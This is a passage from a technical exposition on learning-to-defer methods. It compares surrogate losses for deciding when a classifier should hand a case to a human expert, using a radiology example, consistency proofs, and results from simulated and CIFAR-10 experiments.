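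Σ_i w_i · 𝟙{s ≠ i} = W − w_s = c(s) + (W − max_j c(j)).

The part in brackets does not depend on s, so the weighted error count equals the cost plus a constant, and minimizing one minimizes the other.

For a general ℓ, the earlier proof for cross-entropy with arbitrary costs carries over. Let w_i and W now be averages over the patients with an image x, and let p_i = w_i / W. The expected loss at x is

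W · Σ_i p_i ℓ(i, g),

which is W times the expected loss in an ordinary classification problem where label i has probability p_i. If ℓ is consistent, minimizing this sum gives the highest score to the option with the largest p_i, which is the one with the lowest expected cost. Bounds on the excess error carry over in the same way, with W as an extra factor, although Charusaie and colleagues print the largest single cost where the largest W belongs, which makes their general bound too optimistic.

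One of their examples is a quadratic loss, ℓ(i, g) = −2g_i + Σ_j g_j². Apart from a constant, this is the squared distance between the scores and a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. It needs no softmax. For the X-ray with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, the average weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1.6, so the expected loss is

1.6 · (g_1² + g_2² + g_3² + g_⊥²) − 2 · (0.5g_1 + 0.3g_2 + 0.2g_3 + 0.6g_⊥).

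The slope with respect to g_1 is 3.2g_1 − 1, which is zero at g_1 = 0.3125. The other three scores are 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.375. Cross-entropy gives the same four numbers as shares, but here they are the scores themselves. The quadratic loss has a minimizer even when the expert is always wrong, because the deferral score only has to reach 0, not −∞.

Its drawback is that it penalizes a score for being too high as well as too low. If the radiologist misdiagnosed a pneumonia patient, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). Scores of (2, 0, 0, 0) have a squared distance of 1 from this target, while scores of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) have one of only 0.63, even though pneumonia leads by 2 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. This doesn't matter for a model that can represent any function, but with a small model, getting closer to the target values may turn some correct decisions into wrong ones.

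The requirement that ℓ be consistent has real force in deferral. A well-known multiclass hinge loss, usually credited to Crammer and Singer, asks the true class to beat its closest rival by at least 1:

max(0, 1 + max_{k≠y} g_k − g_y).

In ordinary classification, the loss works as long as some class has a probability above one half. Suppose the top-scoring option b leads the next by δ. The loss is then at least 1 − δ if the label is b and at least 1 + δ otherwise, so its expected value is at least 1 + (1 − 2p_b)δ. If p_b is below one half, any lead makes the expected loss greater than 1. Setting all the scores to zero gives an expected loss of 1, so the minimizer has a tie for the top score.

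With an expert, p_⊥ = a/(1 + a), which never exceeds one half. A class exceeds one half only if η_y > (1 + a)/2. If a radiologist is right 97% of the time on some image and the best diagnosis is right 80% of the time, this hinge loss leaves the top options tied, though deferring is clearly better. This happens more often as the expert's accuracy increases.

### Losses that use the costs directly

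A different hinge loss, from Lee, Lin and Wahba (2004), avoids the problem. It requires the scores to sum to zero, and for ordinary classification it is

Σ_{k≠y} max(0, 1 + g_k).

Every wrong class pays for a score above −1. The true class does not appear in the formula, but its score has to rise as the others fall, because of the zero sum. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020) lists this among the hinge-type losses that are known to be consistent. With costs, the natural version is

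Σ_i c(i) · max(0, 1 + g_i), with Σ_i g_i = 0.

Here the costs can serve as weights without being subtracted from anything. The hinge terms are never negative, so their weighted sum has a lower bound. The same approach failed with logarithms because Σ c(i) log q_i has no lower bound. The hinge loss is also convex, and a network can satisfy the constraint by subtracting the mean from its scores.

For the example image, the expected costs are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The four quantities 1 + g_i must add up to 4, and the expected loss is smallest when all 4 goes to the option with the lowest expected cost, which is deferral. The optimal scores are therefore −1 for each diagnosis and 3 for deferral, with an expected loss of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. If some other option s has the top score, then 1 + g_s is at least 1, and the expected loss exceeds 1.6 by at least the excess cost of s. So the excess cost is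 at most the surrogate excess, and this bound doesn't have the square root that appears in the bound for L_CE.

In *Cost-sensitive Multiclass Classification Risk Bounds* (2013), Ávila Pires, Szepesvári and Ghavamzadeh developed excess-cost bounds for a convex surrogate that goes back to Lee, Lin and Wahba. Mao gave a linear bound for a deferral version of the hinge loss.

A hospital loses information because the optimal scores are (−1, −1, −1, 3) whether the radiologist is right 51% or 99% of the time. The hospital cannot recover η and a from these scores, so it could not add a consultation fee after training, although it could with accurate shares from L_CE.

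A third approach, the one-versus-all loss that Verma and Nalisnick proposed in 2022, keeps those probabilities. It asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option. With the logistic loss Φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and costs between 0 and 1, it can be written as

Σ_i [(1 − c(i)) · Φ(g_i) + c(i) · Φ(−g_i)].

For the deferral score, this is the loss of a binary classifier that predicts whether the expert is right. The loss is convex and consistent. At the optimum, applying 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to each score gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 for the example image, so the probabilities need no correction for a shared denominator.

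The most literal surrogate of all is the expected cost of a system that picks its option at random, with the softmax shares as probabilities:

Σ_i c(i) · q_i.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, used a loss of this form to train classifiers on records where past decisions determined which outcomes were observed, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved. (This is Xiaojie Mao, not the Anqi Mao who wrote the thesis on deferral.) They proved that the excess cost is at most the number of options times the surrogate excess. The bound holds because the selected option s has the largest share, q_s, which is at least 1/(K + 1) when there are K + 1 options. Option s therefore contributes at least that fraction of its excess cost to the surrogate excess.

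So the expected cost is smooth and consistent, with a linear bound. It also does not depend on how the network splits its shares between two correct options. When the radiologist is right about a pneumonia patient, any split between "pneumonia" and deferral has an expected cost of zero, whereas L_CE is at least 1.39.

But like 1 − p_y in the mixture-of-experts objective, this loss isn't convex and is nearly flat where the network is most wrong. With two options of cost 0 and 1, the loss is the share of the second. When the second option's score leads by 0, 5 and 10, the loss is 0.5, 0.993 and almost exactly 1. If the loss were convex, its value at a lead of 5 would be at most 0.75, the average of the other two values. To see how the flatness affects training, suppose the radiologist is right about a pneumonia patient, and the network puts shares of 0.005, 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 on pneumonia,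 heart failure, neither and deferral. The slope with respect to the deferral score is 0.005 × (0 − 0.99), or about −0.005. Under L_CE it is −0.99, about 200 times as steep.

### Comp-sum losses

Mao arrived at the weighted family from another direction, by rewriting the deferral loss. For a chosen option s and a deferral cost c of at most 1, it equals

𝟙{s ≠ y} + (1 − c) · 𝟙{s ≠ ⊥} − (1 − c).

The three terms add up to 0 if s is the true class, 1 if s is a wrong class, and c if s is deferral. The last term is a constant, and the other two are ordinary classification errors, one with y as the correct label and one with ⊥. Replacing each error with a surrogate loss ℓ and dropping the constant gives ℓ(y, g) + (1 − c) · ℓ(⊥, g), which is L_CE when ℓ is cross-entropy and c is the expert's error.

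Mao, Mohri and Zhong pay particular attention to base losses of the form Ψ(q_y), where Ψ is a non-increasing function of the correct label's softmax share. They call these comp-sum losses. Several of them fit into one formula,

Ψ(t) = (1 − t^κ) / κ,

where κ is a constant chosen before training. As κ approaches 0 this becomes −log t. At κ = 1 it is 1 − t, known as the mean absolute error. Values in between give the generalized cross-entropy, and κ = −1 gives 1/t − 1, the sum-exponential loss.

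When the shares are optimal for given average weights, moving a little share from one option to another cannot lower the loss. This requires w_i · q_i^(κ−1) to be the same for every option, so q_i is proportional to w_i^(1/(1−κ)) for κ below 1. The table applies this to the example image. Its last columns are for one training example on which the correct option has a share of only 0.01.

| Base loss | κ | Optimal shares: pneumonia, heart failure, neither, defer | Loss at share 0.01 | Size of slope at share 0.01 | Convex in the scores |
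|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential | −1 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, **0.31** | 99 | 99 | yes |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.13, **0.38** | 4.6 | 0.99 | yes |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.33, 0.06, 0.02, **0.60** | 1.4 | 0.04 | no |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0, 0, 0, **1** (in the limit) | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |

All four losses rank the options in the same order, except that the mean absolute error ties all but the best. They differ a lot in how much weight they give a surprising example. If the hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis for a patient, the sum-exponential loss lets that one record outweigh dozens of others, while the mean absolute error almost ignores it. But the mean absolute error also almost ignores a correctly recorded patient whom the network has badly wrong, and Mao notes that researchers have found it hard to optimize. For κ above 0, the loss is concave in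 the correct option's score, rather than convex, wherever that option's share is below κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.41 for κ = 0.7 and 0.5 for κ = 1. At either value, an untrained network with four or more options starts in that region.

The mean absolute error in this family is the expected cost again. Since the shares sum to one,

Σ_i w_i · (1 − q_i) = W − max_j c(j) + Σ_i c(i) · q_i,

and everything before the last sum is constant in the scores. The non-convexity and the linear bound of the expected cost therefore belong to the mean absolute error as well.

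Mao, Mohri and Zhong also proposed a family that is not a weighted sum of base losses. It starts from the other way of writing the deferral loss, in which one term is active only when the system picks neither y nor ⊥, and replaces that term with a function of the two shares added together:

c · Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(q_y + q_⊥).

When the expert is right, the true class and deferral no longer compete in this loss. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, it is again the expected cost. With the logarithm, it is, up to a factor of 2, a loss that Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023. They introduced it because it has a guarantee for restricted models that L_CE lacks, but they could not determine whether it was Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is when c is the expert's error.

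Their proof, however, assumes an expert whose answer is a fixed function of the input. An expert like that is never more accurate than the best classifier, for the same reason that a radiologist without the records isn't, so the best rule never strictly needs to defer. For a radiologist with the records, the logarithmic version can fail. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, and the radiologist is right 70% of the time whichever is true. With only two classes, q_1 + q_⊥ = 1 − q_2 and q_2 + q_⊥ = 1 − q_1, so the expected loss splits into a part for each class. The part that depends on q_1 is

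−0.65 · 0.3 · log q_1 − 0.35 · 0.7 · log(1 − q_1),

which is smallest at q_1 = 0.195/0.44 = 0.44. The same calculation gives q_2 = 0.19, which leaves 0.37 for deferral. The system therefore answers and is wrong 35% of the time, when deferring would be wrong 30% of the time. L_CE gives weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.7, and correctly defers.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove consistency for arbitrary costs up to 1 when Ψ(t) = 1 − t. The expected cost therefore has both guarantees, but it also has a flat region.

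The practical effect of the choice of loss is less clear. The same researchers compared the losses on photographs with human labels (CIFAR-10H), on tweets and on COMPAS, averaging three runs each. The weighted family with κ = 0.7 and the expected cost both had higher system accuracy than L_CE on all three datasets, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, and most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Coverage differed more. On CIFAR-10H, the system trained on the expected cost answered 77% of the images itself, compared with 64% for the one trained on L_CE, and their system accuracies were 96.6% and 96.3%.

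### Was the 2020 loss new?

Mozannar and Sontag describe L̃_CE as a novel surrogate for cost-sensitive learning, although its weights predate their paper. They acknowledge that consistent surrogates for the problem already existed, and present theirs as a simpler alternative to those that Chen, Gummadi, Harris and Schuurmans derived in 2019.

Lin (2014), in *Reduction from Cost-sensitive Multiclass Classification to One-versus-one Binary Classification*, copies each training example once per option and gives the copy with label i the weight max_j c(j) − c(i). Any algorithm for weighted classification can then train on the copies. If that algorithm is a softmax network with cross-entropy, the total loss on the copies equals L̃_CE. Lin proved that the excess cost of any classifier is proportional to its excess error on the relabelled problem. Charusaie and colleagues' family of surrogates is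 based on this identity.

Lin doesn't claim the procedure is new either, and identifies it with "data space expansion", which Abe, Zadrozny and Langford proposed in 2004. By his account, the weights therefore predate L̃_CE by sixteen years. His stated contributions are the derivation of the weights and a more general guarantee. He also mentions a similar algorithm that Xia and colleagues built in 2007 on LogitBoost, a boosting method that fits a logistic model and so is close to cross-entropy.

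The new part is therefore the application to deferral. Lin's costs are for mistaking one class for another, while Mozannar and Sontag use one entry of the cost vector to record whether a human was right.

 

In older work, Lin reports that data space expansion performs poorly in practice when used directly, and suggests that this is because it makes copies of the same input with different labels. L_CE may have the same problem, since it in effect makes such a copy of every patient whom the radiologist reads correctly.

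Lin's remedy is to compare the options two at a time. For each pair, the training example is labelled with the lower-cost option and weighted by the difference in cost. This removes the conflict in deferral. If the radiologist is right about a pneumonia patient, "pneumonia" and deferral both cost 0, so the patient drops out of that comparison. The pneumonia patients whom the radiologist missed then count towards "pneumonia", and the patients without pneumonia whom the radiologist read correctly count towards deferral. For the example image, with a radiologist who is right 60% of the time whatever the disease, these groups make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the patients, so the comparison correctly favours deferral. The method needs a classifier for every pair, or 6 for three diagnoses and deferral and 55 for ten classes and deferral.

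### Which constant to subtract from

Subtracting the costs from a constant above the maximum cost would also preserve the order of the options. Lin shows that the weights B − c(i) are all non-negative exactly when the constant B is at least the maximum cost. In his example, the costs are (6, 3, 0, 3). With B = 4, the weighted error count equals these costs, but the first option has a weight of −2. With B = 6, the weights are (0, 3, 6, 3), and the weighted error count is (12, 9, 6, 9), which is the original costs plus 6. Lin prefers to set B to the maximum because this gives the label distribution with the least entropy, and so the least random variation if one draws a single label for each example instead of keeping all the copies.

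With cross-entropy, raising the constant B by 1 adds −Σ_i log q_i to the loss on every patient, which pulls all the shares towards equality. For the example image, B = 2 gives average weights of 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.6, and shares of 0.27, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.29. Deferral still has the largest share, but its lead over pneumonia falls from 0.063 to 0.018. A network is now certain to defer only if its expected loss is within 0.0016 of the minimum, compared with 0.0046 for B = 1.

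With the mean absolute error, the constant makes no difference, because Σ_i (1 − q_i) equals K whatever the scores are. Negative weights are also harmless. A hospital that charges 0.2 per consultation can put the cost of 1.2 for deferring to a radiologist who is wrong directly into Σ c(i) q_i, with no extra weight on the wrong diagnoses.

The constant may also vary from patient to patient, as the maximum does, as long as it is the same for every option. The choice of constant and the choice among consistent base losses can change the decisions only when the model cannot represent every function, because they then determine which patients the model fits less well in order to fit the others.

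## A linear model facing two groups of cases

A linear model is the simplest example of a model that cannot represent every function, but a hospital may have good reasons to use one. Training data for deferral are expensive because each example needs both a radiologist's reading and a trustworthy diagnosis, and small models need fewer examples. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) add in *Who Should Predict?* that researchers often take a large pretrained network and train only its last layer, which is linear.

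Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the difficulty with two groups of cases. The expert makes no mistakes in the larger group. In one part of that group, only a complicated curve separates the two classes. In another part, the classes overlap so much that nobody could tell them apart without extra information, such as the radiologist's records. In the smaller group, the two classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters with the same spread, so the best possible boundary between them is a straight line. Another straight line separates the two groups.

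The best linear system sends the larger group to the expert and uses the classifier only on the smaller one. Its error equals the Bayes risk, even though a linear classifier would do badly on the whole population. If the hospital trains the classifier on everyone, the line with the fewest errors overall will probably not separate the classes in either group.

### Training the two parts separately

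The obvious alternative to joint training is to build a classifier, estimate how often the expert is right, and compare the expert with the classifier. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They kept a diagnostic network fixed and trained two small networks on top of it. One predicted whether doctors would disagree about an image, as a stand-in for human error, and the other predicted whether the diagnostic network would be wrong. They then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave doctors the images where the network's predicted error was highest relative to theirs.

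The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of this gain came from extra readings, because Raghu and colleagues reassigned the doctors' freed time to the images they still read. Ranking the images by true error rates worked much better than ranking them by predicted ones, so better estimates could still improve the results a lot.

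Mozannar and Sontag compare their loss with a simpler method that trains one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert is right, then defers when the second is more confident. This method is also Bayes-consistent. With unlimited data and no restriction on the models, the first learns η and the second learns a(x), and comparing them gives the Bayes rule. But the classifier gets no information about the expert, so it can't specialize.

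A small example shows the cost. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, two possible diagnoses and a single measurement x from each image.

| x | Patients | Diagnosis | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 340 | pneumonia | always wrong |
| 0 | 320 | heart failure | always wrong |
| 1 | 340 | pneumonia | always right |

The radiologist's accuracy is extreme here to keep the arithmetic short. A linear classifier on one measurement is a cut-off. The best system defers at x = 1 and puts the classifier's cut-off between −1 and 0, which gives no errors. But no cut-off classifies all three kinds of patient correctly. On its own, the classifier does best by answering "pneumonia" for everyone, which makes 320 errors, while any other cut-off makes at least 340. Once the hospital has settled on that classifier, deferral can't help the 320 patients at x = 0, because the radiologist is wrong about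 them too, so separate training ends with an error rate of 32%.

### Why the 2020 loss has the same problem

L_CE trains both parts together, so one might expect it to find the better system. To see why it doesn't, let p_y = q_y / (1 − q_⊥) be the true class's share among the classes alone. Then −log q_y = −log p_y − log(1 − q_⊥), and the loss becomes

L_CE = −log p_y + [−log(1 − q_⊥) − 𝟙{m = y} · log q_⊥].

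The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier trained on every patient, whether or not the expert is right. The bracket depends only on the deferral share. The two parts affect each other only because both are computed from the same scores, and a flexible enough deferral score removes this dependence.

Mozannar and Sontag's reweighted loss changes the balance:

L_CE^α = −(α · 𝟙{m = y} + 𝟙{m ≠ y}) · log q_y − 𝟙{m = y} · log q_⊥.

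The same decomposition gives −log p_y a weight of α if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. So α controls how much the classifier learns from patients the expert could have handled, and at α = 0 it learns nothing from them.

In the example, the deferral score can rise so steeply between x = 0 and x = 1 that its share is practically zero at −1 and 0 and takes any desired value at 1. The deferral part of the loss can then get as close to its minimum as desired, whatever the classifier does. What remains is

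340 · log(1 + e^{z(−1)}) + 320 · log(1 + e^{−z(0)}) + α · 340 · log(1 + e^{z(1)}),

where z(x) is the score for heart failure minus the score for pneumonia, a linear function of x.

At α = 1, this is an ordinary logistic regression on all 1,000 patients. The pneumonia patients at −1 and 1 balance each other, so reversing the slope of z leaves the loss unchanged. Since the loss is convex, a slope of zero is best. Heart failure then has a share of 0.32 among the classes for every patient, and the system answers "pneumonia" at both −1 and 0. It makes the same 320 errors as it does with separate training.

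Lowering α to 0.5 raises the share of heart failure at x = 0 only to about 0.41, so the errors remain. When α is below about 0.31, the share exceeds one half and the system makes no errors. At α = 0, the patients at x = 1 do not affect the classifier, and a cut-off between −1 and 0 brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

### The simulation

Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on simulated data with 10 measurements per case. In each of 200 trials, they drew two groups in random proportions, with one Gaussian cluster per class in each group and random cluster centres and variances. The expert used the best boundary for one group. All the trained models were linear, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing.

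The experiment compared L_CE^α, for α of 0, 0.5 and 1, with separate training, a reimplementation of the mixture-of-experts approach, and an "oracle". The oracle used each case's group membership to train its classifier only on the group that the expert didn't handle, and to train its rejector to separate the groups. The best value of α was 0.

| Accuracy at α = 0 minus accuracy of | Average difference, points | 95% interval |
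|---|---|---|
| separate training | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| mixture of experts | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| oracle | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

At α = 0.5 and α = 1, the model only matched separate training, as in the small example. Joint training with the consistent version of the loss therefore brought no improvement here. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a linear model cannot both fit the target and adapt to the expert.

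The lead over the mixture of experts is barely distinguishable from zero. The lead over separate training is clear on average but uneven. An interval of that width over 200 trials implies that the difference varied by about 19 points from trial to trial. One likely reason is that the simulated groups are easier than those in the illustration. In 10 dimensions, a hyperplane can divide four random cluster centres in any way, so a single linear classifier can often handle both groups fairly well. It fails only when the clusters are too close together or too widely spread.

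### What α = 0 gives up

The success of α = 0 depends on the kind of expert. Let a_y be the probability that the expert is right given the image and the true label y. Since Σ_y η_y · a_y = a, the expected weights from the earlier discussion of reweighting add up to 1 + αa. Dividing each weight by this total gives the optimal shares

q_y = η_y · [1 − (1 − α) · a_y] / (1 + αa) and q_⊥ = a / (1 + αa).

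At α = 0 the denominator is 1, so the deferral share is the probability that the expert is right, and each class share is the probability that the class is the true one and the expert is wrong. Training is then equivalent to ordinary classification with every case the expert gets right relabeled "defer".

The earlier X-ray examples showed that reweighting can cause needless deferral or a wrong diagnosis. The table compares α = 0 with α = 1 for one case of each. In the first case, the expert is right 70% of the time whichever class is true. In the second, the expert is right 30% of the time on class 1 and never on class 2.

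| η | α | Weight on class 1 | Weight on class 2 | Weight on deferral | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.70 | class 1 | 10% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 | **0.70** | defer | 30% |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 1 | **0.55** | 0.45 | 0.165 | class 1 | 45% |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0 | 0.385 | **0.45** | 0.165 | class 2 | 55% |

At α = 0, the class shares add up to only 1 − a, so the model defers needlessly whenever the expert is right more than half the time but the classifier would be right even more often. In the second case, the classifier's training leaves out the class 1 cases that the expert recognizes, which makes class 2 look more common. The decisions become correct once α exceeds about 0.68 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

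Neither mistake occurs if the expert is always right or always wrong on any given kind of image. Deferring is correct where the expert is always right, and the class weights are just the η's where the expert is always wrong. The simulation is close to this situation because the expert's answer depends only on the 10 measurements, and the clusters are usually far enough apart that the true label almost does too. For most inputs, a(x) is therefore near 0 or 1. A real radiologist is rarely so predictable, and a hospital would have to choose α by testing several values on held-out patients, as Mozannar and Sontag did in some of their later experiments.

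### Realizable consistency

Bayes-consistency guarantees nothing in the two-group problem because it concerns minimization over all functions. Realizable consistency is more relevant. A surrogate has this property for a class of models if, whenever some classifier and rejector in the class make no errors, minimizing the surrogate within the class also gives zero error. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* credits the idea to Long and Servedio, who introduced it for ordinary classification in 2013. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to deferral.

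Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out that neither guarantee implies the other. Bayes-consistency applies to every distribution but only to the class of all functions, while realizable consistency applies to restricted classes but only for distributions on which zero error is possible.

L_mix is not Bayes-consistent, but it is realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling. A class is closed under scaling if multiplying a model's scores by any constant gives another model in the class. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), this holds for linear functions and various families of neural networks. The proof starts with a classifier and gate that make no errors, multiplies the classifier's scores by a large number, and then multiplies the gate's scores by a far larger one.

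- For patients whom the system keeps, the true class has the highest score, so its share p_y approaches 1 and −log p_y approaches 0. The gate's π also approaches 0, so the expert's mistakes on these patients no longer count.
- For patients whom the system defers, the expert is right and adds no loss. The classifier may be badly wrong about them, but its loss has the factor 1 − π, which the larger scaling of the gate makes as small as necessary.

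L_mix can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero. Conversely, every error by the system costs at least ½ · ln 2 ≈ 0.35. If the system defers wrongly, π is at least ½ and the expert's loss is 1. If it answers wrongly, 1 − π is at least ½ and −log p_y is at least ln 2. The error rate is thus at most about 2.9 times the average loss, so bringing the loss to zero brings the error rate to zero as well. (Mozannar and Sontag scale both sets of scores by the same number, which may not be enough if many patients lie close to the gate's boundary.)

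This argument fails for L_CE because −log p_y keeps its full weight on deferred patients. In the example with three kinds of patient, any system without errors must rank heart failure below pneumonia at x = −1 and above it at x = 0. Because z is linear, heart failure must then be even further ahead at x = 1, where all 340 patients have pneumonia. The system defers these patients, so the wrong ranking causes no errors, but scaling up the scores makes L_CE grow without limit. The minimizer of L_CE instead gets the 320 patients at x = 0 wrong. The example therefore proves that L_CE is not realizable-consistent for linear models, as Mozannar and colleagues established in 2023.

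Setting α to 0 doesn't restore the guarantee in general. If one class is certain and the expert is right 70% of the time, always answering with that class gives no errors. But the loss at α = 0 gives a weight of 0.3 to the class and 0.7 to deferral, so the system defers and is wrong 30% of the time. The α = 0 version, which did best in the simulation, therefore has neither guarantee.

### Convexity and computational hardness

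A better convex loss probably wouldn't solve the problem for linear models. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and linear rejector with an error rate even slightly below 50%, even when some such pair makes no errors. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = RP.

The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system can then output 1 only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers 1, so the cases labelled 1 form an intersection of two half-spaces. Learning such an intersection was already known to be hard. In ordinary classification, by contrast, linear programming efficiently finds an error-free linear classifier if one exists.

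Mozannar and colleagues note that a convex loss with the realizable guarantee for linear models would contradict this result. L_CE is convex, so it lacks the guarantee. Their 2023 loss, which adds the shares of the true class and deferral, has the guarantee but is not convex.

One experiment used simulated data with 30 measurements per case, on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together achieve zero error. The expert was always right on one side of a hyperplane and right 70% of the time on the other, where the classifier could be perfect. The 2023 loss came close to zero error, as did a mixed-integer linear program, a slower method that minimizes the number of training errors exactly. Separate training, L_CE^α with a tuned α, and the mixture of experts did not.

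The failure of L_CE^α fits the analysis above. A small α encourages needless deferral to an expert who is right 70% of the time, while a large α makes the classifier fit all the cases. The mixture of experts failed despite the guarantee for L_mix. That guarantee is about the minimizers of the loss and doesn't ensure that gradient descent will find one.

With noisier data and 1,000 training cases, the lowest possible error was about 7.5%. The exact method had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the 2023 loss and 21.4% for L_CE^α.

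### How much joint training can gain

Charusaie and colleagues studied the gap between joint and separate training without any surrogate. They assumed two classes, unlimited data and exact minimization of the error rate. Their bounds use the VC dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With d(H) for the classifiers and d(R) for the rejectors, they state that the worst-case gap Δ satisfies

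1 / (d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R) / d(H).

The lower bound comes from a construction much like the example above, with d(H) + 1 almost equally common kinds of patient whose labels no classifier in the class can all get right. Separate training produces a classifier that misclassifies the rarest kind. If the expert is wrong about exactly that kind, the system gets those patients wrong whether or not it defers, whereas joint training defers another kind and fits the rest. Cut-offs on a single measurement have a VC dimension of 2, so the bound is 1/3, and the 32% in the example is just below it. Hyperplanes in 10 dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so the worst-case gap is at least 1/12, or 8.3 points.

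However, the theorem is too broad as stated. Its proof relies on the classifier being able to fit any d(H) of the d(H) + 1 kinds of patient. Hyperplanes can do this for suitably placed points, but not every class can. Suppose every classifier in a class outputs "no" outside a fixed set of d(H) points, and the class includes every possible labeling of that set. Then the best classifier for all patients is also the best for every subgroup, and separate training loses nothing.

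The upper bound concerns the most favourable pair of classes with the given dimensions, so it does not limit the gap for hyperplanes or for any particular neural network. Charusaie and colleagues did find the expected trend on CIFAR-10, where the advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the rejector fixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Montreuil and colleagues found that training the classifier and the deferral scores together beat training them separately by about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points with 8, 16 and 32 experts respectively.

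Separate training can be better when expert labels are scarce. If a hospital has 100,000 diagnosed X-rays but its radiologist has read only 2,000 of them, separate training can fit the classifier to all 100,000, while straightforward joint training can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues proved a better error bound for separate training in this situation, assuming the model class contains the Bayes-optimal classifier. Under that assumption there is also no reason to specialize, because the best classifier overall is the best on every group. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, separate training also did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data.

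## Tests on images, tweets and chest X-rays

The other 2020 experiments used neural networks instead of linear models. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network large enough to fit every training image, so the amount of data limited it more than its size did. They again compared L_CE mainly with separate training. Both separate training and L_CE at α = 1 are Bayes-consistent, so any gap between them has to come from finite data, tuning or the way the networks learn.

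### An expert who knows some of the classes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, divided equally among ten classes. The simulated expert is always right on the first k classes and guesses uniformly among all ten on the rest. At k = 5, the expert is right about 55% of the time.

The classifier was the image network with 11 outputs described earlier, a 28-layer WideResNet. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened it by using a smaller version and no data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). On its own, it classified 90.47% of the test images correctly, whereas a larger, tuned version can reach 96.2%.

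Besides separate training, the experiment included a mixture of experts and a "class recognizer", which learns to identify images from the first k classes and defers on them. The table gives each system's accuracy in percent.

| k | L_CE^α, α = 0.5 | L_CE (α = 1) | Separate training | Class recognizer | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.92 | 90.41 | 90.47 | 89.54 | 90.40 |
| 2 | 91.01 | 91.00 | 90.56 | 89.51 | 90.40 |
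| 3 | 91.94 | 91.47 | 90.71 | 89.48 | 90.40 |
| 4 | 92.69 | 92.42 | 91.41 | 90.75 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 93.66 | 93.40 | 92.52 | 90.64 | 90.40 |
| 6 | 96.03 | 95.06 | 94.15 | 93.25 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 97.11 | 96.49 | 95.50 | 95.28 | 90.40 |
| 8 | 98.25 | 97.30 | 97.35 | 96.52 | 94.48 |
| 9 | 99.00 | 97.70 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 95.09 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *average* | 95.06 | 94.53 | 94.07 | 93.31 | 92.24 |

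Mozannar and Sontag write that the models trained with α = 0.5 and α = 1 beat separate training by 1.01 points on average. In their table, only α = 0.5 comes close, with an average lead of 0.99 points. The consistent version, α = 1, leads by 0.45 points on average and is slightly behind at k = 1, 8 and 9.

The table has no error bars. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 92% is about 0.27 points, not counting variation between training runs. The deficits of 0.06 points at k = 1 and 0.05 points at k = 8 are therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the largest lead at α = 1, 1.01 points at k = 4, is not overwhelming evidence of an advantage.

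So the best loss in this experiment was inconsistent. The inconsistency did little harm because of which classes the expert can identify. At k = 5, the expert is always right about cats but only 10% of the time about dogs. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability p and a dog otherwise. The expert is right with probability p + 0.1(1 − p), so the best rule defers once p reaches 0.474. Reweighting with α = 0.5 multiplies the weight on "dog" by 0.95, which lowers the threshold only to 0.459.

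Reweighting also breaks ties in the expert's favour. When an image clearly shows a cat, α = 1 gives "cat" and deferral equal weight, because both are correct. On new images, however, the network sometimes misclassifies a cat and the expert never does. Setting α = 0.5 gives "cat" half the weight of deferral, so the system defers.

The published figures for k = 5 fit this account. At α = 1 the system kept 71% of the images, and the expert was right on 89% of the 29% it deferred. Since the expert is right on all images of five classes and on a tenth of the rest, the system must have deferred only about half of the images in those five classes.

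The class recognizer has the opposite fault, as it defers without taking the network's confidence into account. For k up to 3, it did worse than the network alone, because the expert was guessing on every image that the recognizer wrongly assigned to the expert's classes.

### Training on fewer images

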